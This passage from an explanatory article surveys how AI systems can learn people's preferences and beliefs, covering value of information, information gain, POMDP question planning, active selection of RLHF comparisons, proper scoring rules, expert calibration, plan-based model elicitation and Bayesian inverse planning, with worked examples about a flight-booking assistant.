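Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Without asking, the assistant expects a utility of 0.6 from A, 0.4 from B and 0.6 from C, so the best it can expect is 0.6. If it knew w, it would book B when w is 0.3, for a utility of 0.7, and A when w is 0.9, for a utility of 0.9. The average is 0.8, so learning w raises expected utility by 0.2.

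One comparison between A and C is enough to learn w here, because only the traveller with a w of 0.9 prefers A. If the traveller chooses C, the assistant should book B, which the question didn't mention. Errors reduce the value of the question. If travellers pick the wrong flight one time in ten, the assistant should still book A when they choose A and B when they choose C, but the expected values of these bookings are only 0.84 and 0.64. The average is 0.74, so the question is worth 0.14. The assistant should ask it if that gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the traveller.

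Chajewska and colleagues applied the method to prenatal testing. Doctors were recommending tests to all women over 35, although the tests carry a risk of miscarriage. In the researchers' model, the best choice depended heavily on how each patient felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The model had more than 70 outcomes, too many to measure each with its own series of gambles. Their system asks about the single gamble with the highest EVOI, updates its probabilities, and then chooses the next gamble, which may involve a different outcome. It stops when the expected loss from making a recommendation now is below a chosen threshold.

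A gamble can use any probability from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions. The researchers showed that the system needs to consider only a finite number of them, at least when the patient's utilities for different outcomes are statistically independent. The best place to divide the range of a utility is always a point where two courses of action are equally good. With the three flights, this happens where w is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. A question that divides the range anywhere else can't be more valuable than the best of these three.

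Many shopping sites show several products at once, which both recommends them and asks the customer to choose. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, proved that if the system looks only one question ahead, the set of products from which the customer can expect the best choice is also the most valuable set to ask about. This holds even though the products most likely to please someone are often similar, and a choice between similar products reveals little. If w is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, the best pair to show is A and B, because one of them is sure to be the traveller's favourite and the choice between them reveals w. The researchers also proved a matching result for minimax regret, and found that their results were robust to common kinds of error in people's answers.

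### Information gain

Another approach is to choose the question that teaches the system most about the person, whatever the decision. Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty that an answer would bring. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −(the sum over hypotheses i of pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ)

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. An assistant that has narrowed w to two equally likely values also has one bit, and an error-free answer to "A or C?" removes all of it. No question with two possible answers can provide more than one bit.

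A system that chooses questions by information gain doesn't need to know which decisions it will face, and it won't waste a turn on a meaningless question. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that some earlier methods for training robots could ask a person to compare a movement with itself, which has zero information gain. Information gain also doesn't favor a question just because its answer is hard to predict. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films.

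But information about a person is not always useful. Suppose the traveller has said that they prefer A to C, so w is between 0.6 and 0.9 and A is certainly the best flight. If all values in that range are equally likely, asking whether w is above 0.75 would provide one bit of information, but neither answer could change the booking.

Information gain can also favour the wrong question when there is still something to decide. Let w be 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, and let D be an imaginary flight that scores 0.75 on both cheapness and speed. "A or D?" splits the four values evenly and provides one bit. "A or B?" separates 0.3 from the other three and provides only 0.81 bits, but its answer is enough for the assistant to book the best flight, since B is best at 0.3 and A is best at the other values. Its EVOI is 0.10, compared with 0.05 for "A or D?".

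*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in training robots from human comparisons. Information gain treats uncertainty about every parameter of the reward function as equally important, even if some parameters affect only a few situations. An airline assistant that used it might ask a traveller as many questions about flying with a dog as about price. The criterion also ignores where the robot will work. For example, people might compare movements in a simulator when the robot will operate in a real kitchen.

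Their alternative lets the designer define when two reward functions agree, for example when they rank the robot's possible movements in the same order. For each possible question and answer, the system takes pairs of reward functions that would still be plausible and measures how well they agree. It then asks the question that leads to the most agreement on average. Once all the plausible functions rank the movements identically, further questions have no value, even if the parameters are still uncertain. Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain in learning reward functions that transfer to new settings. This compromise between measuring everything and planning for a single decision suits an assistant that will book many trips for the same traveller.

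These criteria assume that the person will answer. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) weights a question's information gain by the probability of getting a response, which it estimates from how often people have answered questions with the same number of alternatives. A long ranking task that would yield three bits but is answered only 30% of the time then has an expected gain of 0.9 bits, slightly less than the one bit from a comparison that everyone answers and whose two outcomes are equally likely.

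### Planning several questions ahead

The methods described so far are myopic, meaning they evaluate each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which this causes a system to ask no questions.

Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, but the system has no idea which two. It can choose among six risky decisions, each of which gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, or a safe decision worth about 0.75. If it asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it, the other liked outcome could still be on either side. The best risky decision is then worth about 0.73, so the system would still choose the safe one. No single answer can change the decision, so every question has an EVOI of zero. But two or three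 well-chosen questions would identify the pair and raise the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. The example deducts only 0.02 per question, so they are well worth asking.

Boutilier therefore treats elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a model of a series of decisions by someone who cannot see the true state of the world and has to infer it from observations. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which doesn't change during the conversation. At each step the system either asks a question, which has a cost and produces an answer that may be wrong, or makes its final decision. If P is the system's current set of probabilities over utility functions, then the value of being in that position, apart from a discount for delay, is

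V(P) = the larger of
(a) the best expected utility from deciding now
(b) the best, over all questions, of −(the cost of asking) + (the average of V after each answer)

Because V also appears on the right-hand side, a question gets credit for the later questions that it makes useful.

Nobody can solve this equation exactly except in very simple cases. Standard methods for POMDPs assume a finite number of hidden states, but a utility and the probability in a gamble can each take any value between 0 and 1. The system's beliefs also quickly become complicated, because when answers may be wrong, each one can split every piece of the probability distribution in two. Ten answers can turn one simple distribution into 1,024 pieces.

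Boutilier used an approximation that does most of the computation in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, this took more than three hours on a computer of the time, and the system could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose enough that the system frequently kept returning to the same questions or asked nonsensical ones.

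Most systems since then have stayed myopic, and they often lose little by it. *Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system that checks health predictions from wearable devices by questioning people, compared choosing one question at a time with planning three ahead. On synthetic data, the simpler method achieved 94% of the information gain in one or two seconds, instead of more than 30. As the ring example shows, choosing one question at a time would fail when answers are useful only in combination.

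### Selecting comparisons to train a reward model

Developers who use RLHF face the same problem on a larger scale. They may have many thousands of pairs of outputs but can afford to have people judge only some of them. Many methods for selecting pairs come from the statistical theory of experimental design, and they choose the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are most uncertain.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this is the wrong kind of uncertainty if the aim is to learn which output people prefer in each pair. Suppose the model estimates the difference in reward between two outputs as 2, give or take 1.5. That is a wide margin of error, but the first output is almost certainly better. For another pair, the estimate is 0.1, give or take 0.4. The margin is much narrower, but either output could be better, so this is the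 pair to ask about. Their simpler algorithm gives each pair the score

(margin of error) − |estimated difference|

and selects the pair with the highest score. The scores here are −0.5 and 0.3.

The savings can be large in theory. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs of outputs, and the true difference between the outputs is 1 in every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Identifying the better output in that pair takes roughly 1/ε² judgements, because people choose almost at random. A method that uses only margins of error spreads judgements almost evenly across the pairs and needs about d/ε² of them. Zhao and Jun's algorithm stops collecting judgements on the easy pairs early and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 200 judgements instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

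Zhao and Jun also designed a more elaborate algorithm and proved a limit on how many judgements it needs. The main term in that limit is proportional to

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of the largest ratio, over all pairs, of (the variance of the estimated difference per judgement) / (the true difference)²

where "achievable" refers to every possible way of dividing the questions among the pairs. They then proved that no reliable method can need fewer judgements than a fixed multiple of ρ*, so the main term cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. This constant depends on how one-sided people's preferences are. If no output in any pair would win more than 88% of judgements, the multiple is about 0.84 before a factor for the required reliability. If some would win 99.3%, it falls to about 0.05, and the proof leaves much more room for a better method.

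On a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, the simpler algorithm predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. Reward models trained with it also tended to pick better responses from sets of eight, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which keeps the experiment close to the theory but makes it less like ordinary training.

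The theory requires the right answer for every pair, including near-ties. An assistant guided by EVOI would not ask our traveller thousands of questions to separate two flights that differ in utility by only 0.01, because choosing the wrong one would lose only that much. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to do more than identify the best response, because training a language model requires fine distinctions between responses. They leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

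In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether active selection improves the language model and found almost no effect. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and had AI judges compare responses that the model produced during training. With the same number of comparisons, judges preferred the trained model to the original hardly more often under active selection than under random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. Active selection did help when they trained Gemma-2B on harmlessness data. Random selection sometimes destroyed that model's general abilities, reducing benchmark scores by about 10 points on average, while active selection preserved them.

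These findings do not contradict Zhao and Jun's theory, because the selection method was very different. Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in reward. Zhao and Jun's algorithm would tend to avoid such pairs, since the model already estimates that one response is much better. The experiments also covered only one active method and models of up to 7 billion parameters. But they give developers a reason to compare any selection method with random choice before committing to the extra computation.

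## Asking people about their beliefs and mental models

The assistant has to ask what the traveller believes to discover that they are picturing a nonstop flight that no longer exists. Beliefs are easier to check than preferences because they can often be compared with facts, such as whether the flight exists. A researcher can therefore score people's answers and reward them for accuracy.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

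Suppose the traveller thinks the nonstop flight still exists with probability p, and reports a probability q. A scoring rule sets their score for each possible report, depending on whether the flight exists. The rule is strictly proper if reporting q = p gives a higher expected score than any other report.

One simple rule pays q dollars if the flight exists and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. That rule is not proper. A traveller with a p of 0.6 would earn 52 cents on average by reporting 0.6 and 60 cents by reporting 1, so they would do better to exaggerate. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a quadratic rule in 1950. In one version it pays 1 − (1 − q)² if the flight exists and 1 − q² if it doesn't, which gives an expected score of

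p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the score otherwise. But the penalty for small errors is tiny, averaging one cent for a report that is off by 0.1.

Many other scoring rules are proper too. Healy's course slides *ExpEcon Methods*, updated in 2026, also cover beliefs about quantities, such as how long the queue at passport control will take. A scoring rule can elicit the average or the median of such a belief from a single report, but not its variance. A statistic can be elicited this way only if, whenever two beliefs share a value of it, any mixture of them has that value too. Being certain that the queue will take 10 minutes and being certain that it will take 50 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 400. A researcher can instead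 ask for the average waiting time and the average of its square, then calculate the variance from them.

Paying in money may also distort the reports of people who dislike risk. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 0.5 earns 75 cents whatever happens, so a risk-averse traveller may move their report towards 0.5. Economists therefore often use a binarized version, in which the score is a chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who is 80% sure that the flight exists and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning if it does and a 36% chance if it doesn't, or 84% overall. Reporting 0.7 gives chances of 91% and 51%, or 83% overall. A person who maximizes expected utility wants the highest overall chance, regardless of their attitude to risk, and so reports 0.8.

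Another solution is a price list, which resembles the standard gamble. The traveller makes a series of choices between "$8 if the flight exists" and "$8 with a k% chance", where k runs from 1 to 100. The experimenter then picks one of these choices at random and carries it out. The value of k at which the traveller switches to the second option is their probability that the flight exists. Healy shows that this method relies on weaker assumptions, because the traveller never has to combine their own uncertainty about the flight with the odds of a lottery.

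### Do the rewards work?

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by telling students the chance that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one, such as 2 in 10, and then asking them how likely it was that the selected urn was red. All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning $8. Some also saw their exact chances of winning for each possible report, and 41.5% of this group's reports were wrong, compared with 21.7% among students who didn't see those details.

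The details pulled answers towards the middle. When the correct answer was something other than 50%, students who saw the details moved towards 50% in 28.3% of their reports and towards the nearer extreme in 17.2%. Without the details, these figures were 5.8% and 10.8%. The payoffs may explain why. Someone who is 99% sure that the urn is red can report 89% instead, which raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the urn is blue and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it is red. Their overall chance of winning falls by one percentage point, which they may accept for protection against bad luck. Wrong reports fell to 32.5% when students had a calculator that showed their overall chance of winning, but that drop could be due to chance.

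Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men chose to compete more often than women, partly because the men were more overconfident. They found the same confidence gap when participants weren't given payoff details, but when participants were given them, the gap disappeared and confidence no longer helped to explain who competed. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a review by the same researchers, concludes that the most popular methods of rewarding belief reports discourage honest ones.

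At another laboratory, Healy and Kagel found much less misreporting. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, they asked people for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red. Under the binarized rule with payoffs on screen, 96.6% of individuals answered correctly, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no payoffs. On a question about a fair coin, 84.8% of those who saw payoffs answered correctly, compared with 93.7% of those who didn't. Healy and Kagel also had people answer in pairs, and found few signs of deliberate misreporting in their chat messages.

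The difference may come from how participants entered their answers. Danz and colleagues used a slider, on which it is easy to be slightly off, while Healy and Kagel's participants typed a number. Healy and Kagel's two questions also had answers of 60% and 50%, which left less room for a pull towards the middle than the 20% and 80% in the earlier experiment. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull towards the middle, but it reanalyses the original data, so it can't show whether the effect would appear with a different input method.

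Healy and Kagel also tried the improper rule that rewards exaggeration. Reporting 100% would have given people the best chance of winning on the jar question, but 89.8% of individuals still gave the correct answer of 60%. Most people apparently answer the question as asked, without working out what pays best. Rewards didn't help people who couldn't work out the answer. When a question required updating a probability after two draws from an urn, more than 93% of pairs got it wrong under every payment scheme.

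In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that paying people by the binarized rule took them more time and effort than simply asking them, and produced larger errors. This is fairly good news for an assistant, which will not be paying its users for their beliefs. But in these experiments the researchers supplied the information behind the belief, so we can learn less from them about a traveller's vague impression that an airline is usually late, which may not correspond to any particular number.

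*Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (2025) points out that paying people to report their beliefs can also distort what they do. Suppose a student answers a multiple-choice question, then earns a quadratic score for stating the probability that the answer is right. A student torn between two answers can expect a score of only 0.75 for honestly reporting 50%, but is sure to score 1 by choosing an answer they know is wrong and reporting 0%. Unless a correct answer earns a large enough reward of its own, the payment gives the student a reason to answer incorrectly on purpose.

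### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Risk analysts often need probabilities for events with few precedents, such as an eruption of a particular volcano. They ask experts, and since nobody can check those answers in time, they test the experts on other questions. The best-known procedure comes from Roger Cooke's 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. The analyst includes calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For every quantity, each expert gives a median, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

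If an expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true values will lie between the low and high figures, half of them on each side of the median. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. If 8 of 20 true values fall outside an expert's ranges, four at each end, and the other 12 split evenly around the medians, the score is about 0.006.

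Scoring experts on calibration alone would reward vague answers. An expert on flight delays could give the same wide range for every flight and be right nine times out of ten without knowing anything about any particular flight. Cooke therefore also scores how concentrated each expert's probabilities are, and multiplies the two scores to set that expert's weight in the combined forecast. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight.

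People may give too narrow a range because they want it to be useful, not because they are overconfident. A friend might say "about ten minutes" instead of "between two minutes and an hour", for example. Analysts therefore usually explain the percentiles and give experts some practice first. They also have to assume that experts who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the questions the analysts want answered.

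### Mapping a whole mental model

Probabilities don't show how a person's beliefs fit together. The traveller from the first section believes that the assistant can cancel any booking within a day. The traveller may think that the airline allows this, that the assistant has a special arrangement, or that the payment doesn't go through until the next day. Knowing which would help to correct the belief.

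In concept mapping, which Joseph Novak developed in the 1970s to study how children understand science, the researcher asks a person to write down the main ideas in a subject and join them with labelled arrows. For example, a traveller mapping flight booking might draw an arrow from "assistant" to "payment" labelled "holds for a day", which records the belief that the assistant holds the payment for a day. The researcher can compare the map with an expert's to find missing or mistaken links. But people leave out what seems too obvious to mention, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that someone lacks a belief.

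A concept map usually starts from a topic the researcher chose. In 1955 the psychologist George Kelly described the repertory grid, a method for learning which distinctions people make for themselves. The interviewer shows the person three examples of something and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. Given an airline's website, a travel agent and a discount site, a traveller might answer that the first two "let you change your mind" while the third is "final". The interviewer turns that answer into a scale, and the traveller rates every way of booking on it, including the AI assistant. The interviewer then repeats this with other trios. Six ways of booking make 20 possible trios, but people usually run out of new distinctions well before the interviewer has used them all.

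The result is a table of ratings with the person's own distinctions as its rows. Suppose the options that "let you change your mind" are nearly always the ones that "have someone you can phone". The traveller may think that a human agent makes cancellation possible, or may only have noticed that the two go together, and the grid does not show which.

Tutoring systems often ask nothing about the student's beliefs and set exercises instead. Albert Corbett and John Anderson described the standard method, knowledge tracing, in 1994, for a tutor that taught students to write short computer programs. They divided the skill into small rules and assumed that a student either knows a rule or doesn't. For each rule, the tutor keeps a probability P that the student knows it. It also uses the probability g that a student who doesn't know the rule guesses correctly, the probability s that one who does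 know it slips, and the probability t of learning it from one exercise. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

P(known | correct) = P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

and the tutor then allows for learning:

new P = P(known | answer) + [1 − P(known | answer)] × t

Suppose the estimated probability that a student knows a skill, P, starts at 0.4. The student has a 0.2 chance of guessing correctly without the skill (g), a 0.1 chance of slipping despite having it (s), and a 0.1 chance of learning it after each exercise (t). A correct first answer raises P to about 0.78, and a wrong one lowers it to about 0.17. A second correct answer in a row raises P to 0.945, and a third to 0.989. Corbett and Anderson's tutor moved students on when P reached 0.95, so a student who answered every exercise correctly would do three.

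Unlike concept maps, knowledge tracing allows for lucky guesses and careless mistakes. But it only estimates whether the student knows the correct rule. Two students with a P of 0.17 may hold different mistaken ideas, and the tutor has no record of those ideas.

### Asking for a plan

A method from robotics is designed to recover the mistaken ideas as well. *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a worker who is used to one robot and has to start working with another. The new robot tends to topple when it turns with its torso raised or its arm out. The old one didn't, so the worker may not know about the danger. The new robot needs to find out what the worker thinks it can safely do.

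The robot represents the worker's beliefs as a planning model, which is a list of actions, each with preconditions that must hold before it can take place and effects that hold afterwards. Some entries in the worker's model are uncertain. Each of these may be present or absent, so n of them make 2ⁿ candidate models. The aim is to find the worker's model, whether or not it is correct.

In the example, the robot is unsure whether the worker thinks moving requires a lowered torso, a tucked arm, both or neither, so there are four candidate models. The robot describes a starting situation, in which it is in room A with its torso raised and its arm out, and asks the worker for a plan to get it to room B. It could ask about each precondition directly, but Grover and colleagues expect this to work mainly with experts, because other people may not think in terms of preconditions.

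| What the worker thinks moving requires | The worker's plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing special | move |
| A lowered torso | crouch, move |
| A tucked arm | tuck, move |
| Both | crouch, tuck, move |

If each belief leads to a different plan, one answer identifies the worker's model. In the published example, however, two beliefs lead to the same plan, because "tuck" in Grover and colleagues' action list lowers the torso as well as tucking the arm. A worker who believes in both requirements and wants the shortest plan would say "tuck, move", and so would a worker who only worries about the arm. The example would work if "tuck" affected only the arm.

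Even with the published actions, two questions are enough. In the first, the robot starts with its torso lowered and its arm out. A worker who thinks the arm matters will say "tuck, move", and one who doesn't will say "move". In the second, the arm starts tucked and the torso raised, so any step before "move" shows that the worker thinks the torso matters.

Grover and colleagues call a question like this a distinguishing query, meaning that its answer depends on whether the worker believes in a particular precondition or effect. Such a question can fail if the worker sees a way to reach the goal without the uncertain action. If the worker thought that the robot could also reach room B on a trolley, their plan might not include "move", and the robot would learn nothing about that action's preconditions. The robot therefore looks for a goal that the worker can reach only, or most easily, through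 the uncertain action. The question can also fail if a second uncertain precondition could explain the same answer. To prevent this, the robot arranges the starting situation so that all the action's other possible preconditions already hold, as in the two questions above.

The worker may not need to describe a plan. If there were no "tuck" action, the robot could start with its torso lowered and its arm out and ask whether it is possible to reach room B. A worker who says no must believe that the arm has to be tucked. When "tuck" is available, both kinds of worker will say yes, because the one who believes the arm has to be tucked is thinking of tucking it first. The robot then presents a plan with only "move" in it and asks whether it would work.

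Grover and colleagues tested their program on four standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and directing a planetary rover. It asked an average of about 3.7 questions when four entries were uncertain and about 9.3 when ten were. Roughly half of the questions asked whether a given plan would work. Generating the questions took about two seconds for four entries and 26 to 30 seconds for ten, and the robot can do this in advance.

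Ten uncertain entries make 1,024 candidate models, but asking about each entry separately would take only ten questions. The program needed nine or ten, saving less than one question per problem on average. To do much better, the robot has to ask for plans that settle several entries at once, as the question in the table was meant to, but the program found few chances to do this.

No people took part in the evaluation, which used the standard description of each problem as the human's model and checked the program's questions against it. The results therefore show that the questions work on an ideal respondent, but not whether a warehouse worker would understand them or give answers that reflect what they do on the job.

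The method assumes that the person gives the lowest-effort plan that would work according to their own model, but real people add unnecessary steps. A worker who doesn't know about the danger might tuck the arm out of habit, or because it looks tidy. The robot would then conclude that the worker does know, and might leave out a warning they need. The noisy choice model described earlier would make the robot less certain. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the worker believes the arm matters. If everyone who believes it tucks the arm, and so do 10% of those who don't, then seeing "tuck" in the plan raises that probability to 91%, not 100%. Grover and colleagues leave such imperfect answers to future work. Asking whether a given plan would work relies less on the lowest-effort assumption, since the worker only has to judge a plan.

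They also assume that the worker's true model is among the candidates. A worker might know that an extended arm is dangerous but think the new robot tucks it automatically. That worker's plan would be just "move", and the robot would infer that the worker sees no danger in an extended arm. It may then explain a risk that the worker already understands and never correct the mistake about tucking. More questions about the same two preconditions won't help, because none of the candidate models includes the belief that the arm tucks automatically. A concept map or an ordinary conversation might have revealed it.

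### What a question tells the person

People also draw conclusions from the questions they are asked. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning how someone wants their dishes put away. It has already learned that the dishes should go in a stack, but not how high to carry them, so it shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. The question with the highest information gain might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot would learn a lot about height from the answer, but the person may think it hasn't learned to stack the dishes.

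The researchers modelled how people draw such conclusions. The robot's knowledge, z, consists of the average and the spread of each feature, such as height, across the movements it might choose if it had to act now. The person expects the movements in a question to have a similar average and spread:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−‖(average and spread in the question) − z‖²)

Suppose the robot would always place the dishes zero distance from the stack, while its carrying height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. A question that shows two movements, with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 and perfect stacking in both, matches this knowledge exactly. If one of the movements instead leaves the dishes a distance of 1 from the stack, the average and the spread of that distance are each off by 0.5. The squared differences add up to 0.5, so the person would consider this question about 61% as likely as the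 first.

To test the idea, Habibian and colleagues showed 50 people online videos of a robot asking questions chosen to reveal its knowledge. From the questions alone, participants correctly judged which preferences the robot was sure about. But questions chosen only for this purpose teach the robot little. In simulations, it learned about as slowly as when it asked at random. The researchers therefore had the robot maximise

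(information gain) + λ × (the probability the person gives to the robot's actual knowledge)

where λ sets how much the second goal matters. As the robot learns more, there is less information left to gain, so its questions increasingly show what it has learned.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm with both kinds of questions. They noticed no significant difference in how well the robot learned their preferences, but they found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing. In a second study, another ten people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It had usually learned enough after two to four questions. Participants answered all twelve questions without deciding it was ready when the questions were chosen only for information gain, but they typically stopped after about six with the combined questions. The groups were small, but the difference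 was large, and it means a method that needs fewer questions in theory can take more in practice if people can't tell when to stop.

In these studies, the questions changed what people believed about the robot. Habibian and colleagues did not test whether the questions also changed how people wanted their dishes put away. But Grover and colleagues set out to measure beliefs about a robot, so their questions could alter the answers. If a robot asks whether it can move with its arm out, a worker who had never thought about the arm may suspect that it matters and say no. The robot would then record a belief that the worker didn't have until it asked, though the question might make the worker safer.

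## Inferring beliefs and wants from behaviour

Questions take up people's time and can change what they believe. An assistant can instead learn from what people do anyway, such as when the traveller books flights, cancels them or closes pages of results without choosing anything. The bookings also show trade-offs the traveller would struggle to state, such as how much they would pay to save an hour. Sometimes there is also no good moment to ask. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) point out that it is intrusive, and perhaps inefficient, for a robot to ask people how they picture it. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a household helper that sees someone pick up a second plate, revises its guess about how they are laying the table, and fetches tableware before they ask.

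To learn from behaviour, an assistant needs a model of how beliefs and wants lead to actions, which it then applies in reverse.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a machine learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, assumed that the person being observed acts optimally. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so early methods picked one by a rule of thumb.

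In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed a Bayesian form, which gives every candidate reward function a probability and uses the noisy choice model as the likelihood. Take the travel site where w is the traveller's weight on cheapness, and suppose w is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The assistant sees the traveller pick flight A, the cheapest (utility w), over flight B, the fastest (utility 1 − w). If β is 5, the probability of this choice is

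exp(5 × 0.9) / [exp(5 × 0.9) + exp(5 × 0.1)] ≈ 0.98 if w = 0.9
exp(5 × 0.3) / [exp(5 × 0.3) + exp(5 × 0.7)] ≈ 0.12 if w = 0.3

and Bayes' rule gives

P(w = 0.9 | A) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.89

If the traveller makes the same choice on another trip, the probability rises to about 0.99. The assistant learned this without asking anything, but it was lucky in which flights were on offer. It would have learned very little from a choice between two flights with almost the same price and duration.

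Most behaviour is a series of actions, and some of them make sense only because of what comes later. Nobody enjoys leaving home at 3 a.m., but the traveller may do it to catch flight A. The method therefore replaces the utility of an option with Q(s, a), the total reward the person can expect if they take action a in situation s and then carry on as well as they can. The posterior becomes

P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(reward function) × (the product over all steps of P(a | s, reward function))

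where P(a | s, reward function) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)). Each candidate reward function has its own Q, and finding it means solving a planning problem, so the calculation can be slow.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

If the traveller never saw flight B, their choice of A is much weaker evidence about w. To allow for this, an assistant has to infer what the traveller believed as well as what they wanted.

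Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others "theory of mind". *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker et al., 2009) proposed that people do this by inverting a planner. They assume that the other person plans sensibly and work out which goals would have led to the actions they saw. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker et al., 2011) extended the idea to inferring beliefs and desires together.

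*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known test. People watch an animated student cross a campus to buy lunch from one of several food trucks. The trucks park in different places, and the student can't see all of them from the starting point. The viewers then rate what the student believed and wanted.

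Suppose the student can see a Korean truck but walks past it to look around a corner. The student's favourite lunch is worth 10 and the alternative 6, walking subtracts 1 each way, and β is 1. The student thinks the chance of finding a Mexican truck around the corner is either 90% or 10%, and all four combinations of belief and desire start out equally probable.

| Favourite lunch | Chance the student gives to a Mexican truck | Probability of walking on | Posterior |
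|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | 90% | 92% | 69% |
| Mexican | 10% | 18% | 14% |
| Korean | 90% | 12% | 9% |
| Korean | 10% | 12% | 9% |

In the first row, walking on is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5 on average, compared with 6 for stopping at the Korean truck. A student who prefers Korean food gains nothing from walking on, whatever they expect to find. After seeing the student walk on, an observer should be 82% sure that they prefer Mexican food and 78% sure that they expected to find it. If the only truck around the corner is Lebanese and the student comes back for Korean food, the observer has still learned that the student probably prefers Mexican food, even though no truck was selling it that day.

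The same method can reveal what people believe about a machine. Brooks and Szafir imagine people walking past a robot arm that is packing a box. Someone who is sure the arm will stay near the box passes close by, while someone who thinks it might swing out keeps farther away, even though both are heading for the same place.

To test this, the researchers had 102 online participants steer a character across a grid to one of three goals without bumping into a virtual robot in the middle. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting square or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, the researchers explained how the robot would behave, gave participants a practice round, and repeated the explanation until participants could predict its next move. The researchers therefore knew how each participant expected the robot to behave.

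Their program calculated how probable each of a participant's moves would be under each of the four pictures, then multiplied the probabilities along the route. The picture it rated most probable was correct in 45.2% of trials (25% for guessing), and the correct picture was among its top two in 78.5% (50% for guessing). Most of its mistakes confused the stationary robot with the one that had a fixed destination, or the random robot with the chaser. People can safely pass close to a robot that stands still or follows a predictable path, but they keep away from one that might run into them. Their routes apparently showed whether they thought the robot was safe more clearly than why they thought so.

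In that test, the program was given the participant's destination. When it had to infer the destination too, accounting for different beliefs about the robot did not clearly work better than treating the robot as a fixed obstacle. Each participant also held one of four beliefs that the researchers had just taught them, whereas a real passer-by might believe something not on the program's list.

### Language models that build the model

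Researchers used to build these models by hand, specifying the campus, the trucks, and what the student could see and might want, then starting again for each new scene. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIRAS, a system that uses a language model to build them from a written description of a scene and a series of video frames. The language model first writes the rules of the scene in a planning language, listing the objects and the possible actions. It then lists the beliefs and goals the person might have, how much they might dislike each action, and what they can see. Next, it converts each frame into a symbolic map, one grid square at a time. A separate inference program calculates how probable the person's moves are under each combination of beliefs and wants, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination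 is given those moves.

Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on 78 scenes from the 2017 food-truck experiment. They measured the correlation between its answers and viewers' average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

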